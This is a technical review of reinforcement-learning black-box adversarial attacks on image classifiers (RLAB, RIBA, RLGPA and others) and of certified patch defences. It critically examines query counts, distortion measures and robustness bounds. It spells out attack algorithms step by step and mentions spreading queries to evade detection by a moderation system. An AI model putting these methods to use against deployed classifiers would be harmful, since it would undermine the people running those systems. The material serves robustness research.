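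The group's earlier papers reported an average L2 distance of about 4 on ResNet-50, with 169 queries. The later papers don't explain the drop to 2.48. A more thorough clean-up might account for it, since clean-up reduces the distortion without changing the number of steps.

The reported L∞ distance of 0.07 also looks wrong. It equals the standard deviation of the noise, but the largest of more than a thousand random values would normally be about three times that.

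### Four filters

RLAB lets users choose the type of distortion, which the group calls a filter. They tested four on ResNet-50.

| Filter | Mean queries | Mean L2 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Brightness | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Dead pixels | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Every filter fooled the classifier on every image. (The 166 queries for Gaussian noise don't match the 178 in the main results, although the L2 figures are the same.) The agent can also mix filters, choosing one at each step. In one published example, a mixture took 176 steps and reached an L2 distance of 4.45.

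The L2 distance is a poor way to compare filters. Dead pixels have a mean distance of 13.58, more than five times that of noise, but this corresponds to only about 250 pixels, or 0.5% of the image, if each goes from middle gray to black. The L2 distance doesn't show whether a camera with that defect would be more or less of a problem than one with slight noise.

Sarkar and colleagues describe these distortions as natural and present RLAB as a more suitable test of non-malicious damage than other attacks. Noise does occur naturally, but a camera sensor adds it everywhere, while RLAB picks the squares where it does the most harm. An L2 distance of 2.48 spread evenly over the image would change each colour value by about 1.6 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which would hardly ever change ResNet-50's prediction. RLAB therefore measures resistance to carefully placed noise, and a classifier that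 does badly on it could still work well on images from a noisy camera.

### Square size and noise strength

Larger squares generally need fewer queries but cause much more distortion.

| Square size | Mean queries | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4×4 | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8×8 | 188 | 17.52 |
| 16×16 | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32×32 | 114 | 63.45 |

With the largest squares, RLAB uses about a third fewer queries but causes 26 times the distortion. A distance of 63 is more than twice what adding the noise once to the whole image would give, so RLAB must have added noise to many squares several times.

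The advantage of 2×2 squares may be smaller than it looks. In the 2023 version of this table, the L2 distance for 2×2 squares was 4.03 and all the other rows were the same as in 2025, so the group seems to have updated only its preferred setting. The table of noise strengths has the same problem, with a new figure for the chosen strength and old ones for the rest. In both versions, weaker noise took more queries, up to 981 at a tenth of the usual variance.

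Another of the group's papers, *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023), also reports a mean L2 distance of 2.48 on ImageNet. But its appendix lists a square size of 8×8 for all its ImageNet experiments, and the table above gives a distance of 17.52 for that size, so one of these figures must be wrong.

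### Retraining on RLAB's images

The failures RLAB finds can also serve as training data. The group trained ResNet-50 for five more passes on images from one attack, then tested it on images from the others. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Retrained on images from | Error under SimBA | Error under Square Attack | Error under RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | – | 55.83% | 88.60% |
| Square Attack | 99.80% | – | 97.80% |
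| RLAB | 7.81% | 51.61% | – |

Retraining on RLAB's images protected the network well against SimBA, but against Square Attack it helped hardly more than retraining on SimBA's images. The table has no error rate for a network facing the attack it was trained on, which is the case that matters most if an attacker also has RLAB. A separate chart shows that RLAB needed more steps and more distortion to fool the network after retraining.

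It is also unclear whether the attacks were run again on each retrained network. Sarkar and colleagues write that they evaluated each attack on the same 1,000 samples, which could mean the same original photographs or the same finished adversarial images. Reusing finished images would be a much weaker test, because they were made to fool the network as it was before retraining. SimBA normally fools almost every undefended classifier, so an error of 7.81% would be remarkably low for a new attack.

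The group also measured robustness to ordinary damage with CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They calculated degradation as the average error on the corrupted images minus the error on clean ones.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 29.0 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| CutMix | 31.5 | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| AugMix | 13.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
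| RLAB images | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

RLAB's images gave the smallest degradation on all three networks, but a small degradation doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate. For example, a network with 20% error on clean images and 26% on corrupted ones degrades by 6 points. One with 5% and 18% degrades by 13 points but is more accurate on both kinds of image. The group doesn't give the clean error rates alongside these figures.

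CutMix, which helped a lot against PatchAttack's textures, was the worst method here on two of the three networks. It seems to make a network more robust to patches but not to noise and blur.

### A fixed test set made by an agent

RLAB can also produce a test set for other classifiers. Sarkar and colleagues saved each image when it first fooled a classifier, then multiplied the distortion by two, three, four and five to get harder versions. They compared this test set with ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, on networks that had ranked well for robustness to corruptions.

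At the highest severity, RLAB's blurred images had a mean L2 distance of 25.6, less than a third of ImageNet-C's 79.8. They were still slightly harder for NoisyMix, a network trained to resist corruptions, which correctly classified 87.5% of the clean images, 48.3% of ImageNet-C's and 43.1% of RLAB's. AlexNet was more accurate on RLAB's images (22.3%) than on ImageNet-C's (12.8%).

Freezing the images gives up an examiner's main advantage, its ability to adapt to the model under test. RLAB made these blurred images by attacking ResNet-50, so they target that network's weaknesses, and other networks may have different weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the noisy images that RLAB made by attacking VGG-16 did not transfer to the robust networks.

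### What counts as a query

RLAB's low query counts depend on how the group counts queries in the sensitivity analysis, the second step of the loop. To measure how one square affects the true class's score, a black-box attacker has to add noise to that square, submit the image and read the new score. Testing 12,544 squares at each of 178 steps would take about 2.2 million queries per image, and testing which squares to restore would add more.

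The group's papers never define a query, but they probably count one per step. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues write "number of steps/queries" in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, and the benchmark paper has "number of steps (queries)". The training loop also stops after 3,500 iterations, which is also the query limit. So 178 is almost certainly the average number of times RLAB changed the image and checked the label.

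The number of queries used by the sensitivity analysis is much harder to work out. Sarkar and colleagues write that they apply noise to all the squares "at every step", which suggests the 2.2 million. In the printed algorithm, however, the analysis comes before the loop and would run only once per image, taking about 12,700 queries in total. But with a single run, the ranking would soon be out of date, and there is no noise to restore before the first step.

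The 2025 paper suggests that the analysis needs even less computation, describing it as a "one-shot filter operation" that takes a few GPU cycles. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the image, and the number of squares affects only about 10% of it. If every square needed its own run of the classifier, enlarging the squares from 2×2 to 32×32 would cut the work by a factor of 256.

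The group doesn't explain how it gets thousands of separate sensitivities from so little computation. A single run on an image with noise in every square would take that little, but it returns one set of scores, which isn't enough to tell which square changed them. One backward pass through the network could estimate the effect of every square at once, but it requires computing the gradient, so RLAB would no longer be a black-box attack.

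Running the analysis quickly on a GPU doesn't reduce the number of queries anyway, and a commercial service would charge for each one.

Square Attack's 401 queries include every image it submits. On ResNet-50, RLAB would need more queries than that if each step took more than 2.25, including the one that checks the label. If the sensitivity analysis took just two queries per step, RLAB's total would be 534. RLAB's advantage over Square Attack and the other attacks that count every query is therefore unproven, and if the analysis does test each square separately, RLAB needs thousands of times more queries than they do.

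The targeted results also suggest that each RLAB step uses more information than one query provides. On Inception-V3, Square Attack needed about three times as many queries for a targeted attack as for an untargeted one, while RLAB's count rose only from 132 to 180. An attack that measures the effect of thousands of squares before every move could plausibly keep the increase that small.

The clean-up also needs queries, because RLAB has to check that the label stays wrong and measure how the scores change. The group doesn't report how many. If the 178 queries cover only the main loop and the 2.48 is the distance after clean-up, the headline result includes the clean-up's effect on distance but not its queries.

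The count almost certainly leaves out training too. One pass over 80% of ImageNet's validation set (40,000 images) at 178 steps per image would take about 7 million steps, even without the sensitivity analysis. The trained agent can then attack new images without starting from scratch, so those steps are spread over every later test.

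## Agents that learn across images and agents that start afresh

Three recent attacks change pixels anywhere in the image and use no patches or textures, but they are a more direct test of what learning adds than the patch attacks are. One trains an agent on thousands of images and then applies it to new ones, as RLAB does. Another, RIBA, trains a new agent for each image, as PatchAttack does. The third, RLGPA, uses a single agent that keeps learning as it moves from image to image.

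### Square Attack, the usual yardstick

The papers on the first two attacks compare them with Square Attack, a random search that carries nothing over from one image to the next. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019) designed it for norm-bounded attacks. When each colour value may change by at most ε, it works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue up or down by ε at random.
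2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new random direction, up or down, for each colour inside it.
3. Query the victim model. Keep the change if the margin between the true class and its strongest rival has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller squares until the label changes. In a 224×224 image the squares start about 50 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000.

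Most of Square Attack's efficiency comes from the shape of its changes. On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05, it needed 73 queries on average and a median of 11. Scattering the same number of changed pixels over the image, instead of putting them in a square, raised the average to 339. Also giving each pixel its own random direction raised it to 401. Squares suit convolutional networks because the filters are small squares too, so a solid square completely fills more of them than any other shape of the same area. The stripes that the attack starts with also matter. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

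The number of queries this attack needs depends heavily on the limit used. With an L2 limit of 5 instead of the per-value limit, it averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50.

### An agent trained on thousands of images

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Agents* that attacks like this waste experience by treating every image as a new problem. They describe an attack as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The state is the current image, its true label and the victim model's scores. In each action, the agent picks five of the image's 3,072 colour values and changes each by up to 0.05, which takes one query.

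They designed two rewards. In RL Max Loss, the reward is the fall in the logarithm of the true class's score, y:

r = ln y(before) − ln y(after)

The attack discards any change that doesn't lower the score and keeps the total L2 distance within a fixed limit, 0.3 in the main tests. Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a reward of only 0.10, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 gives 0.69. PatchAttack instead gives the largest rewards for the first small drops.

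RL Min Norm has no fixed limit and puts the distance into the reward:

r = ln y(before) − ln y(after) + c × (d(before) − d(after))

Here d is the L2 distance from the original image and c is its weight. One formula in the paper applies c to the score term instead, but the rest of the paper uses it as a weight on distance. With c = 0.1, the highest value tested, adding 0.1 to the distance lowers the reward by only 0.01, about as much as a 1% change in the true class's score does.

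The agent learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. For CIFAR-10, the group trained agents on 5,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it used 13,016 images for training and another 13,016 for testing. The agents were about as successful on the test images as on the training images, so what they had learned carried over to new images.

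Each cell below gives the success rate on new images and the mean number of queries in successful attacks.

| Victim model and images | Square Attack | RL Max Loss | RL Min Norm | Min Norm's mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 53%, 335 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 61%, 350 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 31%, 344 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
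| ResNet-50, SVHN | 48%, 263 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 48%, 273 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 29%, 262 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

The headline result of up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries comes from RL Min Norm on VGG-16 with SVHN, where success was 17 percentage points higher. But that agent's images had a mean L2 distance of 0.42, while Square Attack was limited to 0.30. An attacker allowed to change the image 40% more should succeed more often and with fewer queries.

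RL Max Loss had the same limit as Square Attack, so it is the fairer comparison. Averaged over the six tests, its success rate was three percentage points higher than Square Attack's, and it used 2% fewer queries. It clearly outperformed Square Attack's random search on VGG-16 and did about as well elsewhere.

Training raised RL Max Loss's success rate by 9% to 13% on average, depending on the victim model, so the untrained agent already achieved most of the final rate. This makes sense because an untrained agent that keeps only helpful changes is doing a random search.

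The query counts don't include training. In a footnote, Domico and colleagues suggest that a real attacker would spread the training queries over a long period to avoid detection, or train the agent on a surrogate model. They didn't test training on a surrogate, and they don't give the total number of training queries. Training took 1,200 policy updates, and an early version of the paper lists 4,096 steps per update and 32 parallel copies of the environment. If the later experiments kept those settings, training took about 4.9 million queries if the 4,096 steps were divided among the copies, or 157 million if each copy ran 4,096 steps.

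### RIBA: a new agent for every image

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) object that a separate training phase doesn't fit the usual aim of a black-box attack, which is to fool the model on each image with as few queries as possible. Their attack, RIBA, trains an agent on one image and discards the agent once the model's label for that image changes.

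The agent has two parts, an actor that proposes changes and a critic that predicts how well they will work. For a 32×32 image, the actor is just a list of 3,072 means and 3,072 standard deviations, one pair for each colour value. The attack begins with five random changes to give the critic some data, then repeats these steps.

1. Draw a number δ for every colour value from the actor's bell curves. Shift each value by ε × tanh(δ). The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no shift exceeds ε.
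2. Query the victim model and compute the reward, which is the logarithm of the strongest wrong class's score minus the logarithm of the true class's score. Stop if the label is wrong.
3. Store the change and its reward. Update the critic 40 times on stored results, reducing (Q(δ) − r)², where Q(δ) is its prediction and r is the actual reward.
4. Update the actor 120 times to propose changes that the critic rates highly. This takes no queries.

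The reward is the Patch-RS loss with its sign reversed.

In step 4, the actor minimises α × ln π(δ) − Q(δ), where π(δ) is the probability density of the draw. The first term keeps the actor's draws varied, and the program adjusts its weight α automatically. The second term contributes more to the actor's learning, by favouring draws with a higher predicted reward. REINFORCE uses only the reward for a whole draw, but here the actor can use the critic, a neural network, to compute how each of the 3,072 values affects the predicted reward. The critic is in effect a tiny surrogate model for one image. It has more than 18,000 weights and is usually trained on about a hundred results, so its predictions must be rough, but they seem to be good enough to choose the next query.

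| Victim model and images | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA used 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack. However, Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the same network and kinds of image, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings. The tuning had a large effect. RIBA's average rose from 107 queries to 579 without the logarithm in the reward, and to 306 with the standard setting for how varied the draws are. RIBA's agents start afresh on each image, but they use settings chosen through many earlier attacks, and the average of 107 doesn't include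 the queries from those attacks.

The ImageNet results are mixed. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's stripes gave it a much lower median query count, but RIBA did better on the hardest 5% of images, averaging 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779. The group takes this as a sign that RIBA is better on difficult images, but the transformer results suggest the opposite. RIBA had the lower median there but a 52% higher mean, so its slowest attacks must have needed many more queries than Square Attack's. RIBA also draws its changes at 32×32 and enlarges them to fit ImageNet photographs, which may make the model harder to fool on some images.

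RIBA fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier near the top of a public robustness ranking on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD did with full access to gradients.

Submitting several draws together also reduces the number of rounds. With eight draws at a time, the attack needed 24 rounds instead of 107 but submitted about 192 images. This saves time but costs more if the attacker pays per image. The group calls this ability unique to RIBA, but an attacker could also submit PatchAttack's draws between two updates together, since they don't depend on each other.

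### One choice, one reward

In RIBA, every draw starts from the same photograph, and the agent's actions don't affect later states. Each episode consists of one complete choice, one query and one reward. This makes the task a bandit problem, like choosing a position in PatchBandit. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, calls the same arrangement single-step reinforcement learning.

Each PatchAttack sample is also a bandit problem, because the victim model responds only after the LSTM has made its last choice.

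This kind of task involves no long-horizon planning, such as giving up a pawn to win a queen ten moves later. *Policy-based optimization* (2021) points out that one-step episodes are enough when the best action doesn't depend on the state, and it treats the resulting method as an evolution strategy. An evolution strategy samples candidate solutions from a distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the best ones. PatchAttack and RIBA are therefore solving an optimisation problem, so it isn't surprising that a well-designed random search can match or beat them.

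Even when PatchAttack places several patches, no agent plans for the next one. RL Max Loss does have real sequences, since each change builds on the last and the agent receives new scores after every step. Because unhelpful changes are discarded, the agent cannot accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but it can still learn which helpful changes leave room for further improvement.

### RLGPA: learning which search operator to use

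In *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses how to search, while fixed rules determine the pixel changes. The attack targets models that return only the top label, without scores. It starts from an image that already gets the desired wrong label, such as a photograph of the target class. To leave as few changed values as possible, it restores colour values to those of the original photograph, a group at a time, and keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. DevoPatch copes without scores in much the same way, by shrinking a rectangle that already fools the model.

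Each of the agent's seven actions combines a rule for forming and ordering groups with a group size. There are three rules.

- Primary starts with the values that differ least from the original.
- Safe forms random groups and starts with those that differ most on average.
- Memory starts with groups that earlier tests on the same image suggest are safe to restore.

Each group contains about 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the values that still differ. If 100,000 values still differ, that is about 100, 200 or 400 values per group. Each action tests up to 32 groups, using one query per group.

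Memory scores each value by (n⁺ + 1)/(n⁺ + n⁻ + 2), where n⁺ and n⁻ count the successful and failed restorations that included it. A successful restoration removes the value from the search permanently, so every value still in the search has n⁺ = 0. In effect, Memory tries the values with the fewest failures first.

The agent is a DQN whose state is 56 numbers about the search, such as the share of values still changed, the remaining budget and how well each action has worked recently. None of them describes the image itself, so the agent can apply what it learns to other images, even at other resolutions.

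With 20,000 queries per image, RLGPA's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on 75.5% of ImageNet photographs while changing at most 0.5% of values. SparseEvo, an evolutionary search with the same aim, succeeded on 29.0%. On a vision transformer, RLGPA succeeded on 73.0% and SparseEvo on 15.5%. RLGPA starts more slowly. On CIFAR-10, with a looser limit of 5%, it succeeded on 24% of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 90% for SparseEvo. By 2,000 queries it had moved ahead, with 99% to SparseEvo's 95%.

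Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the policy uses what it observes. A state-blind agent gets no information about the search, and a state-shuffled agent gets information that doesn't match the current situation. The table gives results for 100 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries each. An attack succeeds if it ends with at most 1% of values changed (30 of 3,072).

| How the attack chooses its next action | Success | Mean values still changed |
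|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 59% | 35.6 |
| State-shuffled agent, mean of five runs | 48% | 45.4 |
| State-blind agent | 44% | 82.0 |
| Always Memory with medium groups | 57% | 33.7 |
| At random | 46% | 38.0 |
| Untrained agent | 21% | 112.3 |

The full agent did better than the state-blind one on 66 images, worse on 25 and equally well on 9. It also beat each of the five shuffled runs, so the policy uses its observations.

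But a fixed rule that ignores those observations, always using Memory with medium groups, gave results statistically indistinguishable from the full agent's (p = 0.85). The state-blind agent could have learned this rule, since it requires no information about the search, but evidently it didn't. It is therefore a poor stand-in for the best attack that ignores the state. The group reports the fixed rule's result and limits its claims accordingly.

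A separate test shows that experience carries over between images. The group let the agent learn on one set of images, froze it and tested it on 20 others. Before any learning, the median number of values still changed was 165. After learning on 40 images, it was 23, and results had improved on all 20 test images. Much of this improvement may be recovery from a bad start, because an untrained network can get stuck on a poor action. In the table, choosing actions at random left about a third as many changed values as the untrained agent did.

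RLGPA's experiments don't settle whether a fresh agent could learn within a single image. RLGPA tried resetting the agent for every image and got results identical to those of the untrained agent, because learning starts only after 128 stored actions and most attacks ended before that. RIBA starts learning after a handful of queries and updates its actor 120 times for each new query, so it gives better evidence that an agent can learn something useful from one image.

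### When training pays for itself

An agent trained in advance has to save enough queries later to repay its training. The number of images needed to break even is

n = T / (q₀ − q₁)

where T is the number of training queries, q₀ is the mean number of queries per image for an attack that starts afresh, and q₁ is the mean for the trained agent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training takes 1,000,000 queries, after which the agent needs 200 queries per image and a random search needs 300. The agent saves 100 queries per image, so it makes up for the training queries after 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 images. If it saved only 10 queries per image, this would take 100,000 images.

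With the lower estimate of 4.9 million training queries, RL Max Loss would break even with Square Attack after about 54,000 images on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, where it saves 91 queries per success. On VGG-16 with SVHN, it saves 18 queries per success and would need about 270,000 images. On the other two networks with SVHN, it uses more queries than Square Attack, so it never breaks even. These figures are rough, partly because the published counts leave out failed attacks. The formula also assumes equal success rates. Where the rates differ, an attacker should compare total queries per success, including those used in failed attacks.

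For PatchAttack and RIBA, T is zero because the query count for each image already includes all the learning. RLGPA is harder to classify because it learns while attacking, so its training queries also produce results. Experience improves those results but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

Training on a surrogate model also reduces T to zero, at least for queries to the victim model. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained two tiny networks to choose the size and colour of each square in Square Attack. They used a surrogate's gradients instead of reinforcement learning, and training took about 10 million runs of the surrogate.

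They then attacked 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 500 queries per image, the learned version lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-designed schedules, but with 5,000 queries the gain shrank to 0.4 points. The benefit lasted longer in targeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, where the learned version still failed on 12.1% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 34.4% for the original attack.

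Like RLGPA's agent, these networks take as input only the progress of the search, such as how many queries it has used and how often recent changes have helped. That is probably why training on 32×32 images still helped on ImageNet. For example, the networks learned to keep the squares large for longer while changes were still succeeding.

The formula gives all queries equal weight, but some may have worse consequences for the attacker than others. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) gives the example of a content moderation system, where some outputs trigger extra review or penalties. An attacker would then need to weight queries by their consequences instead of just counting them, and millions of training queries could become a serious drawback if even a small share of them led to a blocked account.

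## What the cases share, and what their numbers measure

The agents covered so far choose very different things, from a texture to a camera position, and work under different limits.

| Attack | Victim model | The agent chooses | Feedback | When it learns | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack (TPA) | ImageNet classifiers | position, texture and crop | class scores | afresh for each image | patch size and number, queries |
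| Joint face attack | face recognisers | position, surrogate weights, step size | similarity score, surrogates' gradients | afresh for each image | patch size, 250 queries |
| LogoStyleFool | video classifiers | position, size, logo, style | one class's score | afresh for each video | logo size, 300,000 queries |
| RLP | infrared detector | place and gray value of each block | confidence | beforehand | an area on the body |
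| PatchBandit | object detectors | position | confidence | afresh for each image | a patch that can grow |
| Adversarial examiner | classifiers of rendered objects | lighting and camera | true class's score | afresh for each object | 500 rounds |
| RLAB | ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers | how many squares to distort and restore | class scores | beforehand | 3,500 steps, no fixed distance |
| RL Max Loss | CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers | five colour values and their changes | class scores | beforehand | L2 distance |
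| RIBA | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers | a change to every colour value | class scores | afresh for each image | change per value, queries |
| RLGPA | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers | search rule and group size | top label | while attacking, across images | share of values changed, queries |

To judge a model with any of these attacks, a tester counts the images that the model gets wrong, or measures how far those images are from the originals. These figures don't measure robustness directly, because a search can prove that a model fails but can't rule out failures that it didn't find.

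### Attacks give upper bounds

Robust accuracy, R, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does:

R = share of images x for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

Here f is the victim model, y is the true label, and A(x) is the set of all images that the threat model allows an attacker to make from x. An attack tries only some of these images. If f mislabels one of them, x doesn't count towards R. If f labels them all correctly, A(x) might still contain an untried image that f mislabels. The accuracy after an attack, R_attack, is therefore an upper bound on R.

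A failed attack has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible patches. A 20×20 patch has 42,025 possible positions in a 224×224 image. With the eight colours that Patch-RS uses, there are about 10³⁶⁶ combinations of position and pattern. If 10,000 patches drawn at random all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of patches would work. That could still leave more than 10³⁶² working patches, and the attacker needs only one. Even this weak conclusion doesn't hold for a learning agent, because the patches it tries aren't a random sample of all patches.

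The same logic applies to distortion. The smallest distortion that fools the model on image x is

d(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

The distance d(x) from an image x to its nearest adversarial image is at most ‖x_adv − x‖ for any adversarial image x_adv that an attack finds, and a better attack might find a closer one. Likewise, the mean of 3.10% of the image that PatchAttack occluded on ResNet-50 is an upper bound on the mean area an attacker needs, for the images on which PatchAttack succeeded.

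Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, so a tester can combine several by counting the model as fooled on an image if any of them fooled it. Two attacks that each succeed on 60 of 100 images might together succeed on anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on how much they overlap. A weak attack can therefore be useful if it succeeds on images that the strong ones miss.

### Certified defences give lower bounds

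A certified defence proves that, for some images, no patch within the threat model can change the classifier's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides any patch of the assumed size.

For a 32×32 patch, which is 2% of a 224×224 image, the defence uses 36 masks by default, arranged in a 6×6 grid. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so each must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

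1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each prediction that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the network labels the clean goldfinch photograph correctly under every pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch that makes the network output "lionfish" under most of the masks and "bee eater" under a few. One mask hides the patch completely, so the network receives the same pixels as it would from the clean photograph under that mask. It outputs "goldfinch" there, so the first-round labels can't all be the same wrong one.

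In the second round, "goldfinch" passes because the first mask hides the patch, and the network classified the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. "Bee eater" fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer back to "goldfinch". If "goldfinch" is the majority label, every wrong minority label fails in the same way and the defence returns "goldfinch".

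To certify a photograph, the tester checks the clean version under all pairs of masks. There are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 of them, counting each mask paired with itself. The tester doesn't need to run an attack. The share of test images that pass, R_cert, is a lower bound on the defended model's robust accuracy:

R_cert ≤ R ≤ R_attack

An image that fails the check may still resist every patch, so a missing certificate proves as little as a failed attack.

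### Recent certified figures

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a single patch covering 2% of the image, wherever it was placed. It correctly classified 83.9% of clean images, within one percentage point of the undefended network's accuracy.

Later work has changed both the training and the masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improves the certified figure by training the classifier on partly covered images. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to feature maps inside the network instead of the image, in order to save computation. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, use up to four masks at once so that the defence can also certify an image that already contains a patch. (This is a different group from RLGPA's.)

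| Defence on ImageNet | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, trained on covered images | 2% | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 (2%) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 32×32 (2%) | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| MRCert | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.3% | 57.8% |

MRCert can certify patched images, but its certified accuracy on clean ones is somewhat lower as a result. In a test with real 16×16 patches, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE certified none of them, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it can't.

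In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure, 75.5% for a 2% patch, from a single round of masks. They prove that at least k masks cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label, so the 75.5% is not a proven lower bound. When the labels disagree, the rule returns a class that appears exactly six times. If a patch made "goldfinch" and "lionfish" each appear exactly six times, the rule would have two candidates.

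All these guarantees depend on the assumed shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area. It certified 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches. Handling two patches means checking every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that raises the number of combinations from 666 for one patch to 66,711. PatchCURE certifies no images against two patches of 48×48 pixels or larger.

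PatchAttack could use up to eight 2% patches on one image, and a guarantee against a single patch doesn't cover an attack that uses several. The published figures also describe different models. PatchAttack's 0.3% is for an undefended ResNet-50 and the 62.1% is for a defended transformer, so they can't serve as upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

### Both bounds on one model

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) give both bounds for the same classifier. They used PatchCleanser to defend a ResNet-50 that classifies German traffic signs, and tested it with patches covering 2.4% of the image.

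| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under real patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| On signs covered by pairs of masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With the second kind of training, robust accuracy on these 2,000 signs is between 60.0% and 85.7%. With ordinary training, it is between 4.8% and 74.6%, a range too wide to be a useful measurement. The lower bound is so low because one mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

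The upper bound is probably loose too. Saxena and colleagues put each patch at a random location and trained it to fool the network without its defensive masks. An attack on the whole system might lower the 85.7% considerably.

### Success rates under different rules

Mahmood and Rathbun classify each published success rate by whether a success requires a wrong label, whether it must come within a query limit, and whether the image must stay within a distance limit. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate is 92.2%, and they quote 100% for ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack (their table has 98%). These two rates can't be ranked because only Square Attack had a distance limit, which was an L2 distance of 5.

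The scheme's three switches are too few to describe patch attacks, because none of them covers area. PatchAttack is marked as having no distance limit and no query limit, although Yang and colleagues fixed the size of the patches and stopped at 10,000 or 50,000 queries.

Area and L2 distance don't convert into each other. RLAB's mean L2 distance of 2.48, if concentrated in one place, would turn only two black pixels white. Ranking PatchAttack's 3.10% area against RLAB's 2.48 distance would compare resistance to a few strong changes with resistance to many faint ones. A network can resist one kind of change well and the other poorly, as the Feature Denoising network did.

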